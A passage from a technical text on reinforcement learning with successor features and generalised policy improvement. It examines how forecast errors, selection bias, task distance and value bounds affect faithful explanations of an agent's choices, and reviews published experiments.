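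Neither condition guarantees that the breakdown by feature is correct. Suppose the agent's successor features for M followed by π₁ were (3, 9) instead of (8, 4). The predicted value would still be correct at 12, but the explanation would wrongly present M as a way of getting blue tokens. The mistake would affect the predicted value only on another task. If blue tokens were worth 2, for example, the agent would predict 21 instead of 16.

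### Where the errors come from

A predicted value combines predicted successor features ψ̃ᵢ with an estimated task vector w̃. Barreto and colleagues let ε cover the errors in both, but the two kinds of error affect an explanation differently. The total error in a forecast splits as follows:

ψ̃ᵢ·w̃ − ψᵢ·w = (ψ̃ᵢ − ψᵢ)·w̃ + ψᵢ·(w̃ − w)

The term (ψ̃ᵢ − ψᵢ)·w̃ comes from error in the successor features. It can differ between policies, so it can easily favour one over another. It can be as large as the error in ψ multiplied by the size of the task vector. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) has the same product in its error analysis. Larger weights therefore mean larger errors, but also larger margins.

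The term ψᵢ·(w̃ − w) comes from the task vector, and every forecast contains the same mistake w̃ − w. When the agent compares policy i with policy j, the effect of this mistake on the difference is

(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)·(w̃ − w)

An error in w therefore matters only for features on which the two futures differ. Suppose the agent thinks a blue token is worth 1.2 when it is worth 1. Its forecast for M rises by 0.8 if π₁ follows and by 1.8 if π₂ follows, and its forecast for R followed by π₂ rises by 2. The 2ε conditions would then require margins above 4, but the policy margin for M falls only from 2 to 1, and the action margin from 2 to 0.8. M yields 4 blue tokens at once whichever policy follows, so the error about those tokens cancels out of the policy margin.

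For errors of this kind, the range of weights from the feature breakdown is a better test than 2ε. With exact successor features, the agent takes M as long as it values blue tokens between 0.5 and about 1.33, and 1.2 is inside that range. An error in the task vector w is also easier to notice than one in the successor features, because w is a short list of numbers and anyone who knows what a blue token is worth can see that 1.2 is wrong. Checking the successor features would require running the policy and counting the tokens.

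If no weighting of the features reproduces the rewards, some error remains even with exact successor features and the best possible w. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to tasks like this. Let r be the true reward and r′ the closest reward that the features can represent. The GPI policy then falls short of optimal behaviour by at most

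2/(1 − γ) × (gap between r and r′ + gap between r′ and the nearest base task's reward + ε)

where each gap is the largest difference in reward on any single step.

The difference between r and r′ can recur at every step, so it can distort a forecast by much more than its own size. A difference of 0.1 can shift an action value by up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.9. If ε now measures only the errors in predicting values under r′, a margin in this example would have to exceed 2ε + 2 to guarantee that the predicted winner or action is correct.

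The missing part of the reward has no entry in the feature breakdown, and it may distort the other entries. Suppose the commuter dislikes noise, no feature measures noise, and short routes tend to be noisy. When the agent fits w to the observed rewards, short routes will have lower rewards than their length alone would predict, so the agent will underestimate how much the commuter dislikes distance. An explanation would then attribute an effect of noise to distance.

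*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* divides the total shortfall of GPI with successor features into the same parts, each multiplied by a constant. The inference error depends on the distance from the new task to the nearest base task, the reward error comes from the imperfect fit, and the approximation error comes from the successor features. Only the reward and approximation errors make forecasts wrong. The inference error can remain even when every forecast is exact, because the library may contain no policy suited to the task.

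The paper measures all three in a grid of 104 cells, small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. Each feature marks a block of cells. As the blocks became smaller, the reward error fell to zero, but the inference error grew because the same few policies had to cover a larger space of tasks. A designer who adds features to make forecasts more accurate may therefore also need more policies.

The researchers judged errors in successor features by their effect on predicted value, because such a grid has many equally good shortest paths. Two optimal policies can have the same value but very different successor features. The features an explanation cites may therefore reflect whichever of several equally good policies the agent happened to learn.

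Successor features that are correct for the environment where the agent learned them can also be wrong for the present one. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) bounds the resulting error in a value by γκφ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ)², where κ measures the difference in dynamics, φ_max is the largest size of the features and ‖w‖ is the size of the task vector. When γ is 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, so the bound could allow errors larger than most margins even when the environment changes only slightly.

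### Selection bias

GPI selects the policy with the highest predicted value, so an overestimate makes a policy more likely to be selected. Suppose ten policies are equally good after some action, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average about 1.54 too high and about 0.54 above the next highest. An explanation based on these predictions would overstate both the selected policy's value and its lead over the other policies, which is actually zero.

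The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. With a hundred equally good policies, it would be about 2.5. GPI also takes the maximum over actions, so an agent with ten policies and four equally good actions picks the highest of forty predictions, which would be about 2.16 too high. Shared errors reduce the overestimate because they raise or lower all the predictions together. If three quarters of the error variance were common to all ten policies, the overestimate would halve to about 0.77.

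Selection also favours policies that the agent knows little about. Suppose one policy is worth 10 and its prediction has a standard deviation of 3, while another is worth 11 and its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5. The worse policy wins about 37% of the time. When it does, its prediction averages about 13, and it appears to lead by about 2.1 although it is worth 1 less. When the better policy wins, its prediction averages about 11.05, which is nearly right. A listener who sees only the winner's name and margin can't tell whether the better policy won.

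Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) may have seen this happen in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*. They trained a network that can predict successor features even for policies it never trained on. One agent chose among the policies for its four training tasks, and another also considered the network's version of a policy for the new task. The second agent sometimes did worse, especially on tasks with negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think errors in the successor features are a very likely reason, though they add that considering more policies strengthens the theoretical guarantee without necessarily improving performance.

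The same bias can arise earlier, while the agent is learning. In the Q-learning algorithm, the agent adjusts each estimate towards the reward it received plus the highest estimated value in the next state. Carvalho and colleagues point out that taking this maximum biases the estimates upwards. Successor features can be biased in the same way if the agent learns them by a similar method, assuming at each step that the policy will next take the action with the highest estimated value. GPI then takes a maximum over predictions that may already be too high.

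The 2ε conditions account for selecting the policy with the highest predicted value, because ε limits the errors in all the predicted values at once. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this selection. In the example with ten equal policies, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the predicted value would contain the true value 95% of the time for a policy picked in advance, but only about 78% of the time for the winner.

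### What the remedies do to the explanation

Barreto and colleagues knew that an overestimated policy might determine the action, so their agent keeps learning. At every step, it also updates the successor features of the policy that won. It can do this even when it doesn't follow that policy afterward, because the update uses the action the policy would take next. An overestimated policy keeps winning until experience lowers its predicted values. An underestimated policy may never win, in which case this update never corrects it. The explanation keeps the same form, but the winner in a given state can change between visits as the estimates improve.

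Borsa and colleagues stress that it is important to choose candidate policies with low errors. If a designer removes unreliable policies from the library, "π₁ won" means that π₁ had the highest predicted value among the remaining policies. An explanation should mention the removal if a listener might otherwise assume the agent considered every policy it knows.

Another approach is to report the uncertainty without using it to choose actions. Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021), in *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, model successor features with Gaussian processes, which give each prediction a mean and a variance. Their method is for environments that work differently from the ones where the agent learned, and it treats the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones. The agent applies GPI to the means alone, so the winner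 and the margins mean the same as before, and the variances indicate how far to trust them.

Abdolshah and colleagues also prove that, with a probability the user can choose, every predicted value is within a certain number of standard deviations of the true value. These are the local error limits that a margin has to exceed. They are wide because they must hold for every state and action at once. In one of the paper's test environments, a maze with 100 cells and four actions, the formula gives about 6.8 standard deviations after 1,000 observations, for a probability of 95%. Two equally uncertain predicted values would therefore have to be nearly 14 standard deviations apart. The variances depend on a setting for how much the environments differ, which the researchers fixed in advance. If that setting is too low, the explanation will sound more certain than it should.

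An agent could instead account for the uncertainty, for example by subtracting one standard deviation from each forecast before comparing them. In the example of the policies worth 10 and 11, this would reduce the worse policy's chance of winning from 37% to about 12%. But the scores the agent compares would no longer be forecasts of reward. A policy could win because the agent is more certain of its value, and a faithful explanation would have to include that reason.

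Uncertainty can also be a reason to take an action. *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) describes an agent that, while learning a task, takes the action expected to reduce its uncertainty about action values the most. Because the agent chooses such an action for what it will learn, explaining the choice by the base policy with the highest predicted value would be unfaithful, even if that prediction were perfectly accurate.

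Risk-aware GPI, the subject of Gimelfarb and colleagues' paper, deals with a different kind of uncertainty. Its concern is how much returns vary from one episode to the next, which can be large even when the agent knows the average exactly. The agent scores each action and policy by

ψᵢ(s, a)·w + (β/2) wᵀΣᵢ(s, a)w

Here Σᵢ is the covariance matrix of the discounted feature totals, which describes how much each total varies and how they vary together, so wᵀΣᵢw is the variance of the return. A negative β makes the agent avoid risk. With β at −0.1, a policy with an average return of 12 and a variance of 60 scores 9, while a policy with an average of 10 and a variance of 4 scores 9.8 and wins. An explanation that gave only the winner's expected return of 10 would be puzzling, since the losing policy's was 12, so it should also mention the variance.

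In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a grid containing two kinds of trap. It has learned one policy for a task in which both kinds carry a penalty of 20, and another for a task in which neither carries a penalty. On the new task, only one kind carries the penalty of 20. The agent finds the best risk-averse route when it includes the variance of the returns in each policy's score, but not when it compares only average returns, even though both policies were optimal for their own risk-averse tasks. The difference in route comes only from the scoring rule, so an explanation has to include that rule.

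The variance term also complicates the feature breakdown, because it includes terms for pairs of features, which belong to neither feature alone. For a simulated robot arm, Gimelfarb and colleagues ignored these interactions to make the calculation manageable. Ignoring them would make the breakdown simple again, but it would leave out any risk that comes from features rising and falling together.

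The units of reward can also change which policy wins, which they can't do in ordinary GPI. Halving every reward halves the average return but divides the variance by four. The two policies above would then score 5.25 and 4.95, and the riskier one would win.

Risk-aware GPI does not correct errors in the forecasts. In an environment with no randomness, the variances are all zero, so it is the same as ordinary GPI and equally prone to selection bias. Gimelfarb and colleagues' first experiment used exact methods to learn the successor features and variances, to show the effect of risk-aware GPI without approximation errors. Across 128 navigation tasks with traps, the risk-averse agent earned less than an ordinary GPI agent. Traps ended fewer of its episodes as the tasks went on, while the ordinary agent's failures rose slightly. With learned estimates, risk-aware GPI has an additional source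 of error, because the variance estimate depends on the estimate of the successor features. Gimelfarb and colleagues found this hard to manage with deep networks and used a different method to estimate the variance there.

### Wrong but faithful

In the "wrong winner" column of the table, the explanation "π₂ won, by 11.5 to 10.5" is faithful to the computation, just as the false forecast for the empty fridge was. But a listener will probably infer that π₂ is the better policy to follow after M, unless the speaker mentions the error. A speaker who knows that ε is 1.5 can say that the agent predicted 11.5 for π₂ and 10.5 for π₁, and that it is prone to errors large enough to reverse a lead of 1.

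## When the new task is far from the base tasks

Even when every forecast is exact, the winning policy is only the best one in the library, which may contain nothing suited to the new task. That is why the token-collecting agent took R when blue tokens were worth 2, although it could have earned more by starting with M.

To find out how much an agent may be missing, we need to measure how well its library suits the task. The simplest measure is the distance between the new task's vector and those of the base tasks.

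### The distance theorem

Alongside their central theorem, Barreto and colleagues prove a second one for libraries in which each policy is optimal for its own base task. Let w be the new task vector, wⱼ the vector of base task j, and Q* the highest value that any policy could achieve on the new task. Then for every state and action

Q*(s, a) − Q_GPI(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

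The left side is the agent's loss from using GPI instead of an optimal policy for the new task. This comparison is more demanding than the central theorem's, which is only against the base policies. On the right, ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two task vectors, and the minimum selects the nearest base task. The largest size of the feature list on any single transition, φ_max, converts a difference in weights into a difference in reward. The approximation error ε has the same role as before.

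The proof starts with a base task whose reward differs from the new task's by at most δ on any step. Over all future steps, the discounted differences add up to at most δ/(1 − γ), so the best possible value on the new task is at most that much above the best possible value on the base task. The base policy achieves the best possible value on its own task and loses at most another δ/(1 − γ) when the agent uses it on the new task. It is therefore within 2δ/(1 − γ) of optimal on the new task, and GPI does at least as well, apart from the usual penalty for errors. The last step replaces δ with φ_max times the distance between w and wⱼ, because the difference in reward is φ·(w − wⱼ), which can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths.

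The argument uses the policy for the nearest base task only as a standard that GPI must meet. It doesn't require that policy to win in any state.

The limit is often too high to be useful. In Barreto and colleagues' navigation tasks, the agent can pick up twelve objects worth between −1 and 1 each and then reach a goal worth 1, so it can't lose more than 13 in an episode. With feature lists of size 1, the theorem limits the loss to 40 times the distance, which is more than 13 once the distance is above about 0.33. Two tasks drawn at random in this environment are about 1.3 apart on average.

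Barreto and colleagues suggest spacing the base tasks so that every task of interest is within a chosen distance of one of them, which would limit the loss on every task of interest in advance. To keep the loss below 4 in the navigation environment, every task would have to be within 0.1 of a base task. Comparing volumes shows that this would take a library of at least 1,900 policies, even though only three weights vary. For a smaller library, they propose that the agent add a policy only when a new task is further than some threshold from every base task, or, when its memory is full, replace the policy whose task is nearest to the current one.

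### What distance leaves open

The token example has three undiscounted steps, so 3 replaces 1/(1 − γ) in the theorem. The largest number of tokens on one step is 10, so with exact forecasts the loss is at most 60 times the distance to the nearest base task. The table applies this bound to six new tasks, using the same two policies throughout.

| Task vector | Distance to π₁'s task | Distance to π₂'s task | Limit on loss | First action and winner | GPI earns | Best possible |
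|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60 | M, π₁ | 15 | 15 |
| (1, 1.1) | 1.10 | 1.00 | 60 | M, π₁ | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| (10, 10) | 13.45 | 13.45 | 807 | M, π₁ | 150 | 150 |
| (1, 2) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 85 | R, π₂ | 20 | 23 |
| (1, −1) | 1.00 | 2.24 | 60 | L, π₁ | 10 | 10 |
| (−1, −1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 134 | L, π₂ | −2 | −2 |

The winning policy can come from a base task other than the nearest one. When blue tokens are worth 1.1, the new task is closer to π₂'s task than to π₁'s, but π₁ wins because M followed by π₁ is worth 12.4, while the best forecast for π₂ is 11, from R. Distance is measured between the tasks' weights, so it doesn't account for what the policies collect. After M, π₁ collects four blue tokens, although its own task gave them no value.

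The nearest task can also depend on the units of the features. Suppose the designer had counted each blue token as two units. To keep every reward the same, the weight on blue would have to be halved, to 0.55 in the new task and 0.5 in π₂'s task. The distance to π₁'s task would fall to 0.55 and the distance to π₂'s would stay at about 1, so π₁'s task would become the nearest. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that the link between distance and performance depends on the features, and leave open how to choose features so that nearby tasks have similar policies.

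Multiplying the task vector (1, 1) by ten does not change which base policies win, but it increases the distance from 1 to 13.45. The limit on the loss therefore rises from 4 to 5.4 times the best possible total for the task. The task (10, 0) is π₁'s own task in larger units, so π₁ is optimal for it, yet the distance is 9 and the limit is 540. We can fix this by applying the theorem with whichever positive multiple of a base task vector is closest to the new task, because rescaling by a positive number never changes which policy is optimal. The distance is then zero for (10, 0) and 10 for (10, 10), which is ten times the distance for (1, 1).

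Rescaling doesn't help with (−1, −1), where the agent should collect as few tokens as possible. The base tasks rewarded tokens, so this task is further from them than any other except the rescaled one. The agent still acts optimally, taking L and then the two blue tokens. π₂ wins because blue tokens are scarce after L. It would take 2 blue tokens from there, while π₁ would take 10 red ones, so the policy margin is 8. If the explanation calls π₂ "the blue-seeking policy", a listener will probably conclude that the agent wanted blue tokens, although each one gave it a reward of −1. The prediction (0, 2) describes the winner better here than the name of its base task does.

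A greater distance doesn't reliably mean a greater loss, either. The agent loses nothing on (−1, −1), at a distance of 2.24, but loses 3 on (1, 2), at a distance of 1.41. (1, 2) is the only task on which the agent could have made a better choice, yet its policy margin there is 17, larger than on any other task in the table except (10, 10), where every reward is ten times as large.

### Limits from the base policies' own values

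*Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021) shows that the distance theorem is close to the best possible result for someone who knows only the reward functions. An agent with successor features can also calculate how much each policy earns on its own base task, and Nemecek and Parr use this information to obtain much tighter limits.

Their result covers new tasks whose vectors are sums of base task vectors with non-negative coefficients, w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …, where at least one coefficient is positive. Let V*(s) be the most the agent could expect to earn on the new task from state s. With exact successor features,

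maxᵢ (value of policy i on the new task) ≤ V*(s) ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ × (value of policy i on its own task)

The lower limit holds because no base policy can do better than an optimal one. The upper limit holds because any policy's value on the new task is the sum of its values on the base tasks, each multiplied by αᵢ, and its value on base task i can't exceed that of policy i, which is optimal there. Errors in the successor features widen the range at both ends, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) doesn't appear.

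The token task (1, 1) is the sum of π₁'s task and π₂'s task. The agent can collect at most 10 red and 10 blue tokens in an episode, so it can't earn more than 20. Its best forecast is 12, so it can fall at most 8 short of the maximum, whereas the distance theorem allowed a shortfall of up to 60. The true maximum is 15. The agent can't reach 20 because it would have to take L to get 10 red tokens and R to get 10 blue ones, and it can't do both.

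The same calculation works for each action separately, which is more useful for explaining a choice.

| Task vector | First action | Best forecast | Best possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | L | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| (1, 1) | M | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| (1, 1) | R | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| (1, 2) | L | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| (1, 2) | M | 19 | 23 | 26 |
| (1, 2) | R | 20 | 20 | 23 |

An action is certainly optimal if its forecast is at least as high as the upper limit of every other action. On the task (1, 1), M's forecast of 12 rules out L as a better choice, but not R. On the task (1, 2), the agent takes R, and the table shows that M could be worth up to 6 more than R's forecast. M is actually worth 3 more. Neither the margins nor the distance would have identified M as the action that might be better than R.

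Nemecek and Parr use the limits to decide whether an agent should learn a new policy. At the starting state, the agent divides the gap between the limits by the size of the lower one. If the result exceeds a threshold η, the agent learns a policy for the new task and adds it to the library. Scaling the rewards scales both limits by the same factor, so the units of reward don't affect the decision. For (1, 1) the ratio is 8/12, or about 0.67, so an agent with a threshold of 0.1 would learn a new policy, which would collect 7 red and 8 blue tokens.

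With three policies, there may be several ways to write a new task vector as a sum, and Nemecek and Parr use linear programming to find the one that gives the lowest upper limit. Suppose the next task is (1, 1.1). The agent can treat it as the task (1, 1) plus a tenth of π₂'s task, which gives an upper limit of 15 + 1 = 16. The new policy earns 15.8, so the ratio is only 0.013 and the agent leaves its library unchanged.

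The researchers tested the rule in three environments. The first is a grid with four sections, each containing three equally long paths with one object per path. In each of the 12 base tasks, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 2 for picking up one particular object. They then generated 1,573 more tasks by averaging the rewards of every group of two to five base tasks, and presented them in 10,000 different orders. They computed the successor features almost exactly so that forecast errors would not affect the results.

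With a threshold of 0.1, the agent avoided learning a new policy for about two thirds of the tasks. For the same tasks, the distance theorem's upper limit exceeded the researchers' own upper limit by far more than the gap between their upper and lower limits. Raising the threshold, which allows a smaller library, affected the upper limit mainly below about 0.2 and the lower limit mainly above that. Nemecek and Parr explain that the lower limit depends on whether the library contains enough different behaviours, while the upper limit also depends on how closely the base tasks cover the space of task vectors.

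In the second environment, the agent crosses a grid of different terrains. Each of the seven base tasks penalizes one type of terrain, and the other 128 tasks combine these penalties, each with a coefficient of 1 or 30. A threshold of just 0.01 reduced the number of stored policies by about a third, which suggests many of these tasks had nearly the same solution.

The third environment is a simulated robot arm that taps targets, with neural networks predicting the successor features. There were 12 base tasks and 286 combinations of two or three of them. At higher thresholds, the upper limit rose considerably but the lower limit hardly changed, because the best base policy was already close to optimal on most tasks. The agent couldn't have known this in advance, so a wide gap means only that the library might be poor for the task.

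Adding an optimal policy for the current task to the library also makes the explanation less informative. No other policy can have a higher forecast for any action, so the new policy wins or ties everywhere. "The agent took M because the policy for this task won" is true, but a listener learns very little from it. Explanations that name an older policy are more informative, but they are available only when the agent relies on the policies it already had.

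### Tasks with negative weights

Nemecek and Parr's upper limit doesn't apply to (1, −1) or (−1, −1), since no sum of the base tasks with non-negative coefficients has a negative weight. Kim, Park and Kim (2022), in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction. If a coefficient is negative, the agent benefits from doing badly on the corresponding base task, so the upper limit has to include how badly a policy could do. For each action it becomes

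Σᵢ max(αᵢQᵢ, αᵢCᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the value of policy i on its own task, and Cᵢ is a lower bound on the value of any policy on that task. The term for task i is αᵢQᵢ when αᵢ is positive, as in the earlier result, and αᵢCᵢ when αᵢ is negative. If no tighter bound is available, Cᵢ can be the lowest possible one-step reward divided by 1 − γ.

In the token example, Cᵢ is 0 because the agent can't collect a negative number of tokens. On the task (1, −1), the agent collects at most 10 red tokens and at least 0 blue ones after L, so L is worth at most 10. The forecast for L followed by π₁ is also 10. The upper limits for M and R are 8 and 3, so L must be the best action, although the distance theorem allowed a loss of up to 60. On (−1, −1), the upper limit is 0 for every action and the agent's forecast is −2, so its loss is at most 2, compared with the distance theorem's limit of 134.

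Kim and colleagues used these limits to correct poor forecasts, a different purpose from Nemecek and Parr's. Some agents rely on a universal successor features approximator, the kind of network that Borsa and colleagues trained. Its forecasts may be poor when the new task is unlike the training tasks, for example when the agent has to avoid something it learned to approach. Constrained GPI raises any forecast below the lower limit to that limit and reduces any forecast above the upper limit to that limit. The agent then chooses its action in the usual way, without further training.

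Kim and colleagues tested the method in Scavenger, an 11-by-11 grid with 20 objects belonging to two or four classes. In each training task, one class was worth 1 and the others nothing. In the test tasks, every class was worth either 1 or −1, so all but one included a class to avoid. The team trained eight agents for a million steps each and compared constrained GPI with ordinary GPI using the same networks. Constrained GPI scored notably higher both with two classes and with four. It also matched or outperformed networks that had learned to respect the limits during training.

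| Classes of object | Best values raised to the lower limit | Best values reduced to the upper limit | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 23.94% | 43.01% | 22.11% |
| Four | 5.60% | 46.86% | 20.78% |

So nearly half of the highest values were above the upper limit before the correction. If the limits were accurate, an explanation that quoted one of these values would have stated a higher reward than any policy could achieve. The correction changed only about a fifth of the actions, so in many cases the agent would have chosen the same action with or without it, but the uncorrected explanation would have given an impossible value for that action.

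The researchers also trained 16 agents to move a simulated robot arm toward one of four points. Each test task gave every point a weight of 1 or −1, with −1 rewarding the agent for moving away from the point. Constrained GPI again did better than ordinary GPI, especially on tasks where at least half of the weights were negative. It also tended to help most on the tasks where it changed the most actions. Most of these changes came from the upper limit, so overestimated forecasts were the main problem.

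The last test used DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment that the agent sees in first person. The agent had to find an object in a room and learned its own features from the images. Kim and colleagues trained eight agents with the object in the left half of the room and tested them with it in the right half. They trained another eight with the object within two cells of the centre and tested them with it further away. Constrained GPI did better than the other methods in both cases, but every method did much worse when the object was further away than in training, so the limits only partly made up for what the networks had failed to learn.

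Constrained GPI doesn't change the agent's choice or the winning policy when the agent's library contains only its original base policies. The lower limit is the best of those policies' forecasts, and, as Kim and colleagues note, it can't exceed the upper limit. The limits only add information to the explanation.

When a network makes the forecasts, correcting one changes what the explanation should cite. If the lower limit replaces a forecast, the new value belongs to whichever base policy had the highest forecast for that action, so that policy is the real winner. If the upper limit replaces it, the new value combines the results of several policies on several tasks. It isn't a forecast for any one of them, so it would be wrong to say that a policy "won with 17". A faithful explanation would say that the network's forecast was higher than 17 and the agent reduced it to 17 because no policy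 could earn more.

Kim and colleagues describe two situations in which the method may help little. If the lowest possible reward is extremely low, Cᵢ is too, and the upper limit is then too high to correct much. The method may also help little if the successor features of the training tasks have large errors, because the limits come from those features and become unreliable. They left the error terms out of their experiments because they assumed the errors were small.

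### Tasks in a changed environment

A task vector describes only rewards, so two tasks can have the same vector and still need different behaviour because actions have different effects. *Robust Successor Features* extends the distance theorem to this case. The method describes each environment by a second list of weights, which determine the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Let κⱼ be the difference in dynamics between the new environment and the one where the agent learned policy j, from 0 for identical environments up to 2. The loss is then at most

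2/(1 − γ) × [φ_max · minⱼ (‖w − wⱼ‖ + κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1 − γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖ · maxⱼ κⱼ/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ]

where ρ is the largest error in the learned successor features. If every κⱼ is zero, only the distance and the error remain, as in the original theorem.

The term with the minimum measures how well the most suitable base policy would do, so one policy from a similar environment is enough to keep it small. The term with the maximum comes from forecast errors. The method uses the new environment's probabilities for the first step of each forecast and the old environment's probabilities after that, so the forecast for a policy from a very different environment may be far too high. Since any policy in the library can win, this term depends on the least similar environment. One unsuitable policy can therefore weaken the guarantee for the whole library, which it cannot do under the original theorem.

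A change in the transition probabilities can make the bound too loose to be useful. In the paper's experiments, an agent on a grid moves in its intended direction with some probability and otherwise slips to one side. If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the probabilities of the next state differ by 0.6 in total. Suppose γ is 0.9, the features and weights have size 1, and κ is 0.6 for every policy in the library. The bound is then 1,200 even if the rewards are identical and the successor features are exact, although no policy could lose more than 20. The probability of moving as intended would have to change by less than half a percentage point for the bound to fall below 20.

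The method did far better in tests than one might expect from the bound. The researchers trained it in four versions of a 3-by-4 grid, combining two slip probabilities with two per-step penalties, and tested it on 620 combinations. They gave the agent the true rewards and probabilities for each test. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average. A universal successor features approximator trained on the same four versions, with no representation of the slip probabilities, chose it in 86.7%. The difference is less than one state in a grid of this size.

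The researchers also tested a version trained with different slip probabilities but only one penalty. Its forecasts were the least accurate, with a mean error of 0.263, compared with 0.063 for the full method and 0.131 for the approximator. Yet it chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, more often than the approximator did. If errors raise or lower the forecasts for all actions by similar amounts, the same action still ranks first. An explanation of such an agent's choice may therefore cite a seriously wrong forecast for a good action. The researchers didn't measure whether the winning policy was correct, so the results don't show how often the explanation would have named the wrong one.

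### Adding a warning to the explanation

The margins compare options within the library, and the gap between a forecast and an upper limit is how much more a policy outside it might earn. For the task (1, 2), the usual explanation would be "The agent took R because π₂ won, by 17 over π₁." This is correct but too reassuring. A better version would add that the forecasts are 20 for R and 19 for M, and that a plan starting with M might earn as much as 26. The listener then knows that π₂ is the best of the available policies and that the library may be too limited to show which action is best.

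The warning has to be worded as a possibility, because a wide gap between the upper limit and the forecast can be a false alarm. On the task (1, 1), the upper limit for M is 17 and the forecast is 12, but the agent earns 15, which is the maximum. The robot-arm results show that this can happen across a whole set of tasks. A narrow gap is stronger evidence because it limits how much the agent can be missing. On (1, −1), where the gap is zero, the explanation can state that no other first action would have been better. These conclusions assume that the successor features are accurate enough for the limits to hold and that the environment hasn't changed.

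When no upper limit is available, an explanation can still give a weaker warning based on the distance between the new task and the base tasks. The distance itself would mean little to most listeners, especially as it depends on the units of the features, so it is more helpful to say how the tasks differ. For example, the explanation could say that the agent learned its policies when tokens were worth collecting and now has to avoid them. This also prepares the listener for a winning policy whose name no longer fits its role, such as a blue-seeking policy that wins because it would pick up only two tokens.

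## Experiments with trained agents

A GPI agent finds the winning policy whenever it chooses an action, so any experiment with one could record which policy won. Most published experiments report only the return, the total reward the agent earned. A good return shows that the agent usually chose well, but not that the right policies won, since errors can change the winner without changing the action.

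### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues tested GPI on navigation tasks in the paper that introduced it. The agent starts in one of four rooms and has to reach a goal in the farthest one, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the three classes of object take new random values, which creates a new task. Each run has 250 tasks. The agent learns a policy for each task and keeps them all.

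Over 30 runs, the agent's average return was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse. That method also keeps every old policy, but it picks one at the start of each episode, favouring those with the highest returns so far, and follows it for part of the time. Policy reuse had about twice the return of Q-learning, which started afresh on every task.

Barreto and colleagues also ran their agent without GPI, so that it always used the policy for the current task. This version beat policy reuse at first but later did no better, while the agent with GPI stayed ahead of both. Comparing old policies must therefore have improved the agent's actions. This supports citing old policies in explanations generally, but it doesn't show which policy was responsible for any particular action.

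At each step, the algorithm already identifies the winning policy, which is the one with the highest forecast for any action, and then takes that policy's best action. The usual form of the rule gives the same action. Barreto and colleagues published the returns but not which policies won.

A list of winners from this agent would have needed careful reading. Each new policy's successor features start as a copy of the previous policy's, so the two have identical forecasts at the beginning of a task, and the policy margin is zero whenever either of them wins. A policy's name also refers to different behavior during and after its task. During the task, the agent updates the new policy's forecasts as if it will keep choosing by GPI. After the task, any further updates assume that the agent will follow that policy's own choices. The list would also have to leave out the 15% of the agent's steps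 that were random exploration.

In the second experiment, a simulated arm with two joints moved its tip to one of 12 targets. The agent trained on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each. Its features measured how close the tip was to each of the 12 targets, so the agent could also compute forecasts for the other eight. Whenever it trained on a target, its return for that target soon became nearly optimal, and its returns for all the others rose too. Barreto and colleagues again reported only returns.

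For an untrained target, an explanation might be that the policy for target 3 won. This would mean that, of the four trained policies, it was predicted to keep the tip closest to the new target. Barreto and colleagues defined each of the four policies as the GPI policy for its target, so each one drew on all four sets of successor features and was not a simple habit of moving to its own target.

Barreto and colleagues also had to stop untrained policies from winning. The natural reward for this task is minus the distance to the target, which makes every true value negative. With a γ of 0.9, a policy that stays 0.3 away from the target on average is worth about −3. A new network might predict a value near 0 and win before it has learned anything. The researchers therefore added 1 to every reward, which raises the policy's true value to about 7. This adds the same amount to every policy's true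 value, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but it makes an untrained network much less likely to win.

### Which policies won in a three-dimensional room

In their 2018 study, Barreto and colleagues recorded which base policy won. The agent saw a room from a first-person view and could pick up four types of object. Whenever it took one, another of the same type appeared elsewhere, and the episode ended after a minute. Each of the four base tasks gave a reward for one type of object and none for the others. The nine test tasks included some with only positive rewards, some with only negative rewards and some with both.

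The researchers compared two versions of the agent. One used only the four base policies, so it only had to learn the task vector on a test task. The other also learned a policy for the test task and compared it with the base policies. For this second version, the researchers plotted how often each policy won as training went on.

On tasks with only positive rewards, the new policy won a few times early on, but after that the base policies mostly won. The agent kept alternating between them, and it earned almost the same reward with the new policy as without it. On tasks with negative rewards, the new policy won more and more often until it usually won, and the agent that had it eventually earned more than the one that didn't.

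The explanations would therefore have been most informative on the tasks with positive rewards, where the winning policy was usually one for collecting a particular type of object. On the tasks with negative rewards, more and more explanations would have named only the policy for the current task.

The result on positive tasks is odd. The new policy lost most of the comparisons, but an optimal policy with exact forecasts would have won or tied at every step. Either the new policy was still worse than the base policies in many states, or forecast errors made it lose comparisons it should have won. The plots don't show which, and the returns don't either, because both versions earned about the same. The plots also come from a single run and don't show how close each comparison was.

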